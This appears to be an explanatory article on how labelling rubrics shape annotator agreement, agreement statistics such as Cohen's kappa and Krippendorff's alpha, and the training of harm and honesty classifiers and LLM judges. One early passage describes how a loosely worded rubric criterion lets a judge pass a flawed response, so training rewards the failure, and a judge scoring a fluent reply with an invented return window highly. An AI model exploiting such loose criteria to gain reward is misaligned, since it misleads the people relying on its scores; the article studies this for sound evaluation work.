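# How Labelling Rubrics Affect Annotator Agreement and the Generalisation of Harm and Honesty Classifiers

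## Labelling rubrics and measures of agreement

A labelling rubric is a written set of instructions for assigning a label or score to an item. In artificial intelligence, the item is usually a piece of text, such as a chatbot's reply, and the label records a judgement about it, such as whether it is harmful or deceptive. Content moderators call this kind of document a policy, and dataset builders often call it labelling guidelines. Companies and researchers use the labels to train and test classifiers, programs that sort new text into the same categories, and to train the models that score a chatbot's answers during its training. A rubric's wording affects how often the people applying it choose the same label, which researchers call inter-annotator agreement, and how a classifier trained on those labels handles unlabelled text.

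### From rubric to trained model

An annotator is a person who assigns labels under a rubric. A large language model (LLM) often does the same job, in which case it is called an LLM judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a harm classifier. Developers write a policy, gather thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content under it, and train a classifier on them. The policy text isn't used in training, so the classifier has to infer the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If annotators consistently misread the policy, the classifier therefore learns their misreading, and changing the policy requires retraining.

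The gpt-oss-safeguard models are policy-conditioned classifiers, which means they receive the rubric along with each item they classify. Human labels still entered at an earlier stage, when OpenAI trained the internal tool behind these models by rewarding it for verdicts that matched the correct judgements of human experts.

Labels also steer the training of chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training pushes the chatbot towards responses that the reward model scores highly. A newer variant puts an LLM judge directly into the training loop. In the version that *RubricArmor* (2026) sets out, the judge checks a response against each criterion in a rubric and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The reward is then

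reward = criteria passed / total number of criteria

A response that passes four out of five criteria earns a reward of 0.8. If the fifth criterion is worded so loosely that the judge wrongly passes the response, the reward rises to 1.0 and training reinforces the failure that the criterion was meant to catch.

For this reason, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, treat the rubric and the judge as one measuring instrument, so the same judge with two different rubrics counts as two evaluators. In their example, a shop's policy allows 30 days for returning electronics. If the rubric requires only a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer, a judge may give a high score to a fluent reply with an invented 60-day window.

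### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators using the same rubric will still disagree on some items. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes into operational failures (someone misunderstood the task or slipped), policy ambiguity (the wording leaves a case open) and value pluralism (people hold different views about what is harmful). Better training and quality control reduce operational failures, and a clearer rubric reduces ambiguity. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view the labels should record, and redrafting the rubric alone cannot settle that. Majority voting, the usual way to resolve disagreements, treats all three causes alike.

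The researchers looked for each cause in DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. They fitted a short set of if-then rules to each annotator's labels, with conditions such as "the model changes the subject", and compared them with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even where the chatbot responded safely. This looks like plain error, because the task was to judge the reply alone. Others objected when the chatbot dodged an offensive remark instead of rejecting it, or asked a follow-up question on a harmful subject. The experts labelled these replies safe, but the instructions did not clearly settle either case.

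Groups of annotators differed in their values. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot later responded by praising the wonders of nature and asking about Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call the change of subject unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it.

Rules fitted to an annotator's labels show where the annotator disagrees with the experts, but researchers still have to interpret why. An annotator who marks the whole exchange may have misread the task, or may believe that a chatbot should not stay friendly with a person who talks like that. Oesterling and colleagues also concede that ambiguity and values overlap. For example, the principle that outputs should encourage equality is vague, and making it precise requires choosing whose idea of equality counts.

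LLM judges also disagree with each other. Five language models labelled replies about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, and every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the items. Much of this disagreement may come from the material being labelled. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders in several text-annotation studies. In the more reliable studies, a model's average agreement with one human was about 0.89 on texts where two other humans had agreed, and 0.66 where those two had disagreed. The paper attributes the drop mainly to ambiguity in the text or the rubric. Differences in values among the humans could produce the same pattern, so the figures are evidence against model-specific error but don't show whether ambiguity or differing values caused the drop.

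### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It includes agreement that happens by chance. Two annotators who chose between "harmful" and "safe" by tossing coins would match on about half the items, and with three equally likely labels they would match on about a third, so chance alone gives a rubric with fewer labels a higher figure. The figure also rises when one label dominates. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of these measures, gives the example of a category that covers 95% of the items. Annotators who label at random in that proportion would match on 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

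Cohen's kappa, introduced in 1960, corrects for luck. For two annotators,

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is percentage agreement written as a fraction. Expected agreement is the product of the shares of items that each annotator marks harmful, plus the product of the shares that each marks safe. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

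Suppose two annotators label 100 replies and agree on 90. If each marks half of the replies harmful, expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. If each marks only 10% harmful, expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

| | Each marks 50 of 100 harmful | Each marks 10 of 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark harmful | 45 | 5 |
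| Both mark safe | 45 | 85 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The ten disagreements lower kappa more when harm is rare. Of the 10 replies that one annotator marks harmful, the other confirms only 5, compared with 45 of 50 when harm makes up half the data. Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to the proportion of one annotator's uses of that label that the other confirms.

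Kappa depends on both the annotators and the mix of items. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show this in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the verdicts were "yes". When the researchers altered the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

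The same thing can mislead anyone comparing two harm rubrics. A kappa of 0.55 on ordinary traffic, where each annotator marks a tenth of the items harmful, means about 8 disagreements per hundred items. A kappa of 0.75 on a test set where each annotator marks half the items harmful means 12 or 13, despite the higher score. Using the same items for both rubrics helps, but not completely, because a rubric with a broader definition of harm changes the share of items marked harmful, which also changes kappa.

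If one annotator gives every item the same label, kappa is exactly 0, however often the other annotator matches. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), on AI harms that people describe on social media, reports such zeros beside high percentage agreement. It treats them as an artefact and also reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label dominates. Artstein and Poesio defend the low values, arguing that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and that indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement when one category is very common. Their argument is hard to reject for harm labels, because the rare label is usually the one the classifier has to learn.

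Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement to more than two annotators, as long as every item gets the same number of labels. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs who agree. If two annotators out of three mark a reply harmful, for example, one pair in three agrees. The average over all items is the observed agreement. Fleiss' kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance from the pooled labels of all annotators, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own label proportions.

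Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of annotators and tolerates missing labels. It also lets the researcher set the distance between labels, so that on a five-point severity scale a disagreement between 1 and 5 can count for more than one between 4 and 5. According to Artstein and Poesio's derivation, alpha pools the labels as Fleiss' kappa does and adds a correction for small samples. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) is therefore slightly off in calling alpha equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators use plain categories and no labels are missing. The difference is often tiny, and in the worked example alpha comes to 0.80 and 0.45.

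Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, show why it is useful to report raw agreement alongside a chance-corrected score such as alpha. They gave six LLM judges chatbot replies to questions about regulated advice and automated decisions, in English and in five translations, and checked whether each judge gave the same verdict across languages. On whether the reply was safe, Command-A had 98.67% raw agreement across languages but an alpha of 0.09. Llama-3.3-70B had almost the same raw agreement, 98.07%, but an alpha of 0.51. GPT-4o-Mini had 100% raw agreement and an undefined alpha, which happens when a judge gives every item the same verdict and the formula divides zero by zero.

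Papers often describe these scores in words. On one widely used scale from 1977, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These bands are conventions, and other fields set them differently. The 0.18 for the dogs' left eyes is "slight" on that scale and "poor" on two others. Computational linguists mostly adopted a stricter rule from content analysis, under which a score above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. A kappa of 0.70 is therefore "substantial" on the 1977 scale but supports only tentative conclusions under the stricter rule. Klaus Krippendorff, whose work the rule came from, later described even 0.8 as a pretty low standard. Artstein and Poesio called the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". James recommends a confidence interval, which at least shows how much a score might change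 with another sample of items.

### Agreement and validity

Labels are valid if they capture the concept the rubric's authors had in mind, and annotators can agree perfectly on labels that don't. For example, a rubric might define a reply as harmful if it contains any word from a list of forty swear words, and as safe otherwise. Two annotators with a search function would agree on every item, and their kappa would be 1 as long as both labels occur. But they would mark a reply harmful if it repeated an insult to help a bullied teenager answer it, and would mark polite instructions for tracking a former partner's phone safe. A classifier trained on these labels would learn to detect swearing, and it would do very well on a test set labelled under the same rubric.

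Annotators can agree because they share a bias, and Artstein and Poesio compare them to two witnesses of an event who share a prejudice. Language models can be consistent in this way too. In *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026), five runs of one model agreed almost perfectly, but this did not show that they measured the intended concept. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), the three LLM judges agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but followed a pattern of their own. Low agreement does not prove that a rubric is bad either, since the items may be open to more than one honest reading.

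### What generalisation means

Agreement is also a poor guide to what a classifier will learn. Artstein and Poesio report simulations, published by Reidsma and Carletta in 2008, in which the pattern of disagreements mattered more than their number. Very noisy labels could still train a good model if the errors had no learnable pattern, but even labels with high agreement were hard to generalise from when the errors had one. On this account, an annotator who makes random mistakes does less harm than one who always marks the user's words instead of the chatbot's.

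Generalisation is how well a classifier performs beyond its training examples, and the term covers tests of differing difficulty. The easiest uses new items of the same kind, labelled under the same rubric, as in an ordinary held-out test set. A harder test keeps the rubric but changes the kind of item, for instance to another language, another type of harm or the output of another chatbot.

The remaining test changes the rubric, so the correct label can change even though the text stays the same. For example, if a new version of a rubric exempts slurs quoted for teaching, a history lesson that quotes them may go from harmful to safe. A traditional classifier can't respond to this change because it doesn't take the rubric as input. A policy-conditioned classifier does receive the new wording, and the test measures whether its verdicts follow it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026)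 applies this approach to image moderation by training a model under one safety policy, then testing it under both that policy and unseen policies that define harm differently. Such a test needs labels made under the new rubric, because a classifier that ignored the change could still score perfectly against the old labels.

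## Choosing between annotators' own views and one written standard

When annotators' values differ, dataset builders can ask each person for their own opinion or ask everyone to apply a single written standard, even if they disagree with it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) called the first approach descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive annotation, after the distinction in linguistics between recording how people speak and setting rules for how they should.

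### What each kind of label is good for

Descriptive annotation is a kind of opinion survey. Annotators who read the post and report honestly cannot give a wrong answer, so the labels show how opinion is spread and which items divide people. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people in eight countries differed widely over how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country saw support for mass murder as very harmful. The labels can also show how acceptable users would find a classifier's verdicts. As in any survey, researchers must say which population the annotators represent and recruit enough of them, but most of the hate speech and abuse datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed had five or fewer annotators per post.

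Prescriptive annotation suits anyone who needs a classifier to behave in one specified way. A social media company that removes posts under its own policy needs training labels that follow that policy, whatever the annotators think of it. Disagreement between annotators then points to a fault in the rubric or in how someone applied it, which the dataset's builders can look for and fix.

Agreement scores therefore mean different things for prescriptive and descriptive labels. A kappa of 0.3 on prescriptive labels is a reason to revisit the rubric. On descriptive labels, the same kappa may reflect real disagreement or careless annotation, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

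Many dataset creators never choose between annotators' own views and a written standard. Annotators for one widely used hate speech corpus from 2017 worked from a brief definition, but part of it depended on what they thought the writer intended. Another corpus, from 2016, had eleven criteria, one of which was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. Some annotators will treat instructions like these as rules, and others will give their own views. Nobody can tell afterwards which labels are which, so a researcher can't read them as a survey of opinion and a company can't treat them as applications of a policy.

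*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) gives the example of a team collecting posts about sexual minorities. If the team is building a moderation system, it should write precise rules that account for local hate speech law and add reference examples for edge cases. If it wants to study the range of opinion, it can ask annotators, "In your opinion, do you consider this text hateful towards sexual minorities?" The opinion labels would be no use for training a filter that should catch only explicit hate, because annotators would have marked implicit hate as well.

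### The hate speech experiment

Röttger and colleagues tested how much the instructions matter. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 English-language Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order.

The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received a link to detailed guidelines and a request to set their own feelings aside. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition, which counts a post as hate speech if it is abusive and targets either a protected group or people for belonging to one.

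| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Personal opinion | None | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Control | Meets the criteria? | Short definition | 72.50% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | Meets the criteria? | Detailed guidelines | 93.72% | 0.78 |

The higher kappa in the prescriptive group reflects a real drop in disagreement, from about 26% of pairs of labels in the descriptive group to about 6%. Kappa can mislead when one group uses a label much more rarely than another, but the groups were similar in this respect. The percentages and kappas imply that chance agreement was about 0.67 in the descriptive group, 0.68 in the control group and 0.71 in the prescriptive group, which means that one label made up roughly four fifths of the answers in each.

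Asking people about "criteria" and giving them a short definition was not enough to make them agree more. The control group, which received only this, agreed no better than people giving their opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. People with only a short definition seem to fill its gaps with their own views. Labels in datasets built on a one-paragraph definition may therefore be opinions, even though the instructions look like a standard.

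The control's printed prompt lacks the request to set personal feelings aside, so that request may have contributed to the prescriptive group's agreement. The experiment also does not show which part of the guidelines raised agreement, or how much worked examples add to a definition.

The choice of posts also matters, because Röttger and colleagues used only posts from the 2017 corpus on which the three original annotators had split two to one. Disagreement was likely from the start. On ordinary posts, many of them plainly harmless, people giving their opinions would probably agree more often, and detailed guidelines would have less disagreement to remove.

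A kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people read the guidelines in much the same way. It doesn't show that they read them correctly, since the researchers did not compare the labels with an expert's application of the same guidelines. It also doesn't show that the guidelines described hate speech accurately. The researchers trained no classifier on the labels, so the experiment can't show whether the extra agreement would have produced a better classifier.

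### Asking whether a feature is present or a rule is broken

Annotators can apply even a single standard in two ways. They can say whether a comment contains obscene language, and a program can then apply the rule that obscene comments are violations. Or they can read the rule and say whether the comment breaks it. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that the two methods give different answers, although logically they should match.

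The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules on dogs and guidelines for an online forum. Each code listed three features, any of which was a violation. The forum guidelines banned obscene language, threats, and negative remarks about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics. For each code, the researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments that arguably had at least one of the features. Twenty people per item said which features they saw without being told about any code, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported at least one. Another 20 people per item read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

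Balagopalan and colleagues call the first set of labels "descriptive", meaning that they describe features rather than report personal opinions. By that definition, the prescriptive group in the hate speech experiment also produced descriptive labels, because it judged whether posts fitted a category. "Feature labels" and "rule labels" are clearer names for the two sets.

People who labelled features without being told of a rule were more likely to give answers that amounted to a violation than people who were told the rule. On average, the share who did so was up to 8 percentage points higher for clothing and forum comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals, and on 63% of the meals whose feature labels showed at least 20% disagreement. Forum comments, the closest of the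 four categories to AI harm labels, showed the smallest effect on individual items.

Part of the gap could come from combining answers about separate features. If 10% of people would report each of three doubtful features, and the three answers are independent, about 27% will report at least one. But for 11 of the 12 features, people who had read the rule were also less likely to report the feature itself. Missing context doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers told another group the purpose of the features (for example, that forum comments should be respectful), that group's answers still differed from the rule labels, and for comments the share of items with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could mean wrongly accusing someone.

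The researchers trained image and text models on each set of labels, then tested them on new items against people's direct judgements of whether the rule was broken. In all four settings, the models trained on feature labels were less accurate and predicted more violations where people saw none. The average loss of accuracy was about the same as from corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

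For forum comments, replacing a small language model, ALBERT, with a larger one, BERT, improved accuracy by 2.12% when both learned from feature labels. Keeping ALBERT but switching to rule labels improved accuracy by 5.54%. These figures are less certain than the general pattern, because results on the comments varied between training runs and BERT was not always more accurate.

"Accuracy" here means matching the rule labels, which gives a model trained on rule labels an advantage by design. A platform that wanted its rules applied literally might prefer the feature labels and regard giving the benefit of the doubt as an error. Balagopalan and colleagues treat direct judgements of whether a rule was broken as the better target because the system is supposed to reproduce them, though they leave open whether people judge rules best by settling the facts first. Rubric writers can't assume that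 asking whether a feature is present is interchangeable with asking whether a rule is broken. If a classifier will decide whether a chatbot's reply breaks a policy, training it on labels that record only whether the reply mentions a weapon may make it too strict.

### The objection that one standard hides real disagreement

When annotators disagree over values, a single written standard adopts one side's view, and the labels no longer record the other. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that dataset builders often confuse statistical bias with prejudice. An annotator whose labels lie far from the average is statistically biased, but may belong to the group that a post attacks and understand the post better than the other annotators do. In that case, the average label may be the one that reflects prejudice.

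There is good evidence that people judge harm by their own standards. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 chatbot prompts, most of them borderline, according to their own values. When GPT-5 was given one person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.256 when it was given the group's average ratings instead, and 0.386 for random guesses.

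Purely careless ratings would not be predictable in this way. Some of the gain may come from learning that one person scores everything high and another scores everything low, but that difference also matters when a filter uses a cutoff score. Demographic and psychological traits predicted these personal standards poorly, explaining only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. The content of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues note that their choice of prompts limits how much traits could explain. Still, a panel balanced by age and gender may miss much of the disagreement.

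Annotators disagree more about some kinds of harm than others. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, had annotators label replies as harmful or safe. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. Agreement was lowest on replies that expressed pity (0.09) and highest on physical harm and stereotyping. Annotators also gave their highest harm ratings to the kinds of prompt closest to their own experience of disability. The study had only four annotators, so this is only weak evidence that experience affects ratings.

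*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) makes a more direct comparison with a written policy, using AI-generated images. In the study, 637 people, balanced across 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, rated 1,000 images and their prompts. Raters trained in a safety policy had already labelled the same material, and their majority label was "unsafe" for 24% of it. Compared with the wider group, the policy-trained raters missed many cases of bias but fewer cases of violence or sexual content. Two automatic safety classifiers also missed many of the bias cases. All three sources rated 307 of the 450 bias items (68%) safe, compared with 38% of the sexual items and 35% of the violent ones.

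This looks like a gap in the policies, but it could also come from the backgrounds of the policy-trained raters. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about those raters, so they could not separate the two effects. They had also favoured images on which those raters disagreed, which makes the set useful for studying disagreement but a poor guide to how often a policy fails on ordinary images.

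The wider group also left 5,372 written comments. Wang, Díaz and colleagues used these in *Just a Strange Pic* to study how people reason when the categories they are given are bias, violence and sexual content. Many commenters described fear, sadness or disgust, sometimes at images they did not rate as harmful. Some treated a distorted face as disturbing or as a sign of pain. Others judged the prompt as well as the picture, although they had been told to concentrate on the picture. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." People also rated images as more harmful to others than to themselves, and this gap was wider among White annotators (0.34 on a five-point scale) than among Black annotators (0.14).

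The comments show that fixed categories leave out things people care about, such as who might suffer the harm. They also show why unguided opinion can be a poor basis for a filter. A company may well not want to block a picture because the software drew a hand badly, or because a harmless picture came from an offensive prompt. Asking a more diverse group also doesn't always make the labels stricter. For one image whose prompt involved the n-word, every Black annotator chose "safe" and every other annotator chose "unsafe", so a majority vote would have overruled the people the word targets.

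### The reply that a filter must apply some standard

A deployed filter has to allow or block a reply even when people disagree about it. Without a written standard, the filter still applies an implicit one, which depends on whom the company happened to hire and how it counted their votes. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines at least make the chosen belief visible, so people can examine and challenge it. Someone whose post is removed under a written rule can argue that the rule is wrong or doesn't cover the post, but it is much harder to contest the combined opinions of three annotators. Wang and colleagues also accept the need for policies, and offer annotators' comments as a supplement to policy-based evaluation.

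The argument has some force, but only if people outside the company can read the standard. The 300-page guidelines that Facebook's moderators used became public in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them. Whoever writes a standard also has to decide which belief it will encode, and Röttger and colleagues warn that minority views can be left out at this stage if marginalised people take no part. They recommend a diverse group of annotators even for prescriptive work, since every rubric has gaps that annotators fill with their own judgement.

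A written standard also explains the labels poorly if annotators stop consulting it. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) tried to find a way to check whether annotators were using the rubric. Two annotators labelled news sentences as subjective or objective in the usual way, with 12 guidelines to refer to. Another two, who never saw the labels, recorded which guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers then converted their choices into labels.

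The pair working in the usual way said that they came to rely more on their own criteria and consulted the guidelines mainly for hard sentences. They may still have been following the guidelines from memory, but there is no way to check this from their labels. The other pair recorded the guidelines they applied, so someone could dispute each choice. Over two batches of 100 sentences, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 and 0.58 for the labels converted from those guidelines, but only 0.29 and 0.39 for the guidelines themselves. When the two annotators picked different guidelines, they usually still reached the same label. This method took about 150 minutes per batch, compared with 60 for the usual one. Ruggeri and colleagues show that it is workable, but they tested it with four annotators on one task, and the agreement figures could easily change with other people.

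### Keeping each annotator's labels

Dataset builders can avoid part of the dispute by publishing every annotator's label instead of a single majority label. A model can then learn to predict the labels that individual annotators or groups with similar views would choose, or the proportion of people who would choose each label. Perspective, Google's commercial tool for scoring toxic comments, uses proportions. As Bhandari explains, if 3 out of 10 annotators call a comment toxic, the model trains on a score of 0.3 instead of the majority's "not toxic".

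This preserves the minority's view, but someone still has to choose a cut-off. A filter that blocks everything above 0.25 would remove the comment, and one that blocks everything above 0.5 would keep it. Jury learning, a method from 2022, instead has users choose the make-up of a panel, and the model predicts how that panel would judge the comment. Both designs still require a decision about values, but users can change it without collecting new labels.

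Keeping every label also makes quality control harder, because a careless answer and an unusual opinion can look the same. Fleisig and colleagues mention one way to catch careless annotators, which is to include control items on which the researchers are willing to assume that no reasonable person would disagree. They also note that most studies of this kind still score their models against majority labels, partly because a model usually gives a single output and researchers lack other ways to grade it. Collecting enough opinions also costs money and can unfairly burden small communities if researchers keep asking their members to look at abuse.

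In *From Noise to Nuance*, a position paper that draws on 101 annotation studies, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend asking annotators for their reasons and letting them add their own labels. Reasons help to distinguish considered objections from slips. But opinions and reasons don't show how the same people would have applied a policy they never read, so a company with a policy to enforce still needs prescriptive labels. Opinions can help while the policy is still a draft. Wang and colleagues suggest collecting open comments during piloting, when the rubric's writers can still add a kind of harm they had overlooked.

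## Rules, examples and past cases as guidance

A team that has settled on one written standard still has to convey it to annotators. A criterion-based rubric defines each label and states the conditions for applying it. An example-based rubric gives annotators labelled examples and leaves them to infer what the examples have in common. Many rubrics combine the two. A team can also keep a library of past decisions and retrieve those that resemble each new item, using them as precedents, as a court does.

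### One harm rule in four forms

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they want their elderly aunt to leave them her house, and asks how to get her to change her will. A team that wants to label the chatbot's replies as harmful or safe could give annotators rules, examples or past cases as guidance.

| Form | What the annotator gets |
|---|---|
| Criteria | A reply is harmful if it helps the user to deceive, pressure or isolate the relative. Otherwise it is safe. |
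| Examples | Harmful: "Tell her your brother has been stealing from her" (he hasn't). Harmful: "Stop passing on your brother's messages." Safe: "Tell her plainly why you would like the house." |
| Criteria and examples | All of the above, plus one more example: "Ask her on the day she comes home from hospital, while she depends on you" is harmful, because using her dependence counts as pressure. |
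| Precedents | No rule, only similar past decisions: advice to ask a grandfather for his car the week after his wife's funeral (harmful), a draft letter asking a father to update his will after a divorce (safe), and an explanation of how to get a will witnessed (safe). |

Four borderline replies show where these forms differ.

| The chatbot's reply | Criteria | Examples | Criteria and examples | Precedents |
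|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the will while driving her home from a hospital appointment | Open | Open | Harmful | Harmful, if the funeral case applies |
| Send her a letter listing everything you have done for her | Open | Probably safe | Probably safe | Safe, if the divorce letter applies |
| Choose her solicitor and sit in on the meeting | Open | Open | Open | Safe, if the witnessing case applies |
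| Cancel your Sunday visits until she agrees | Harmful | Open | Harmful | Open |

The criteria settle the cancelled visits without anyone having to foresee them, because withholding visits until she gives in is a form of pressure. They don't settle the hospital reply, since annotators can reasonably disagree about whether good timing is pressure. The example-based rubric helps with replies that resemble its examples, but annotators have to guess about the rest. The combined rubric does best here, but partly because its extra example happens to fit the first reply.

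The solicitor reply shows how an annotator can misapply a precedent. The past case closest in subject is about witnessing a will, and its label was "safe". But that case doesn't address the risk that the aunt may not feel free to speak if the user sits in on the meeting. An annotator has to notice that the similarity in subject doesn't make the earlier label apply.

### How Case Law Grounding works

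Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether precedents lead people and language models to better decisions than written rules do. Their method has three steps:

1. Retrieval. Software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. Selection. The annotator reads each retrieved case with its past decision and marks whether it applies. A case applies if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision.
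3. Binding decision. The most common decision among the selected precedents becomes the label. If there is a tie, the closest precedent decides. If the annotator selects nothing, the label comes from the closest of the 15 retrieved cases.

The annotator therefore judges only which past cases are relevant, and those cases determine the label. An annotator who judged only the funeral case relevant would label the hospital reply harmful, whatever they thought of the reply itself.

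Chen and Zhang used two tasks. In the first, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from communities they frequented. In the second, 60 people from the survey platform Prolific rated the toxicity of social media posts on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers split these raters into people who had been targets of toxic posts and people who had only seen them. For comparison, other participants worked from written rules, which were each Reddit community's published guidelines for the first task and a list of signs of toxicity adapted from an earlier study's instructions for the second. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old, did both tasks in both ways.

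Precedents gave more accurate decisions than rules in four of the five groups, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 for the model.

| Group whose judgements were the target | Gain for people (points) | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters who had only seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters who had been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| Reddit's Coronavirus community | 23.3 | 23.9 |
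| Reddit's Games community | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit's AmItheAsshole community | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

Participants judged only 10 comments from Reddit's Coronavirus community, 20 from Games and 30 from AmItheAsshole, and the researchers aimed for three people per comment. The 23.3-point gain for Coronavirus is therefore about seven more correct judgements out of 30. The pattern across groups is stronger evidence than any single figure.

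Chen and Zhang also checked whether it mattered that the precedents were binding. After reviewing the 15 cases, people made their own decision, which did not have to follow the precedents they had selected. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions made from rules. Seeing relevant cases was apparently not enough to improve accuracy, and people went back to using their own judgement.

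That reading is uncertain, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. The fifth group, AmItheAsshole, also contradicts it, since free decisions beat rules there by 20.0 points while binding decisions did not beat rules significantly. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community tolerates ambiguous posts, so the choice of guidance matters less, but this would not explain why free decisions did so well. The researchers tested free decisions only with people, because the model's context window was too short to hold all the precedents.

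### What the target favours

This experiment doesn't establish that precedents are better guidance than rules, because "accurate" meant matching the group's own past judgements. For Reddit comments, the correct answer was what the moderators had done, and for toxicity it was the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. The precedents came from the same records, so they carried information about exactly what the researchers were measuring.

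The toxicity task shows this advantage. Both groups of raters used the same list of rules, although each group had its own target. No one could learn from the list that people who had received abuse tend to give higher ratings, or where a group's 2 ended and its 3 began. Fifteen past ratings from that group gave a fair idea of both. The binding step then kept the answer within the ratings the group had given to similar posts.

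Scoring annotators against moderators' decisions is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce a community's practice, which is the use Chen and Zhang had in mind. Moderators often enforce unwritten norms, and precedents capture these. But the results don't show that precedents help people apply a written policy correctly. If moderators had routinely removed polite criticism that their guidelines allowed, annotators following precedent would have removed it too, and the experiment would have counted them as right.

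A fairer test of a harm rubric would base the correct answers on the written definitions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. The researchers collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two members of the team independently labelled each post, following Bluesky's official label definitions and a shared codebook for edge cases. Their kappa was 0.813, and a third member resolved their disagreements. The researchers then gave language models either Bluesky's written policy or past decisions by its moderation service.

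They scored the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe posts that get flagged). A perfect score is 1. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with past decisions. Only 27 of these posts were unsafe, so the two scores are effectively equal. Gemma 4, a smaller model that anyone can download, fell from 0.52 with the policy to 0.47 with past decisions. With past decisions it flagged 92% of the unsafe posts instead of 67%, but also many more harmless ones. Other downloadable models, such as the Qwen family, also did worse with examples.

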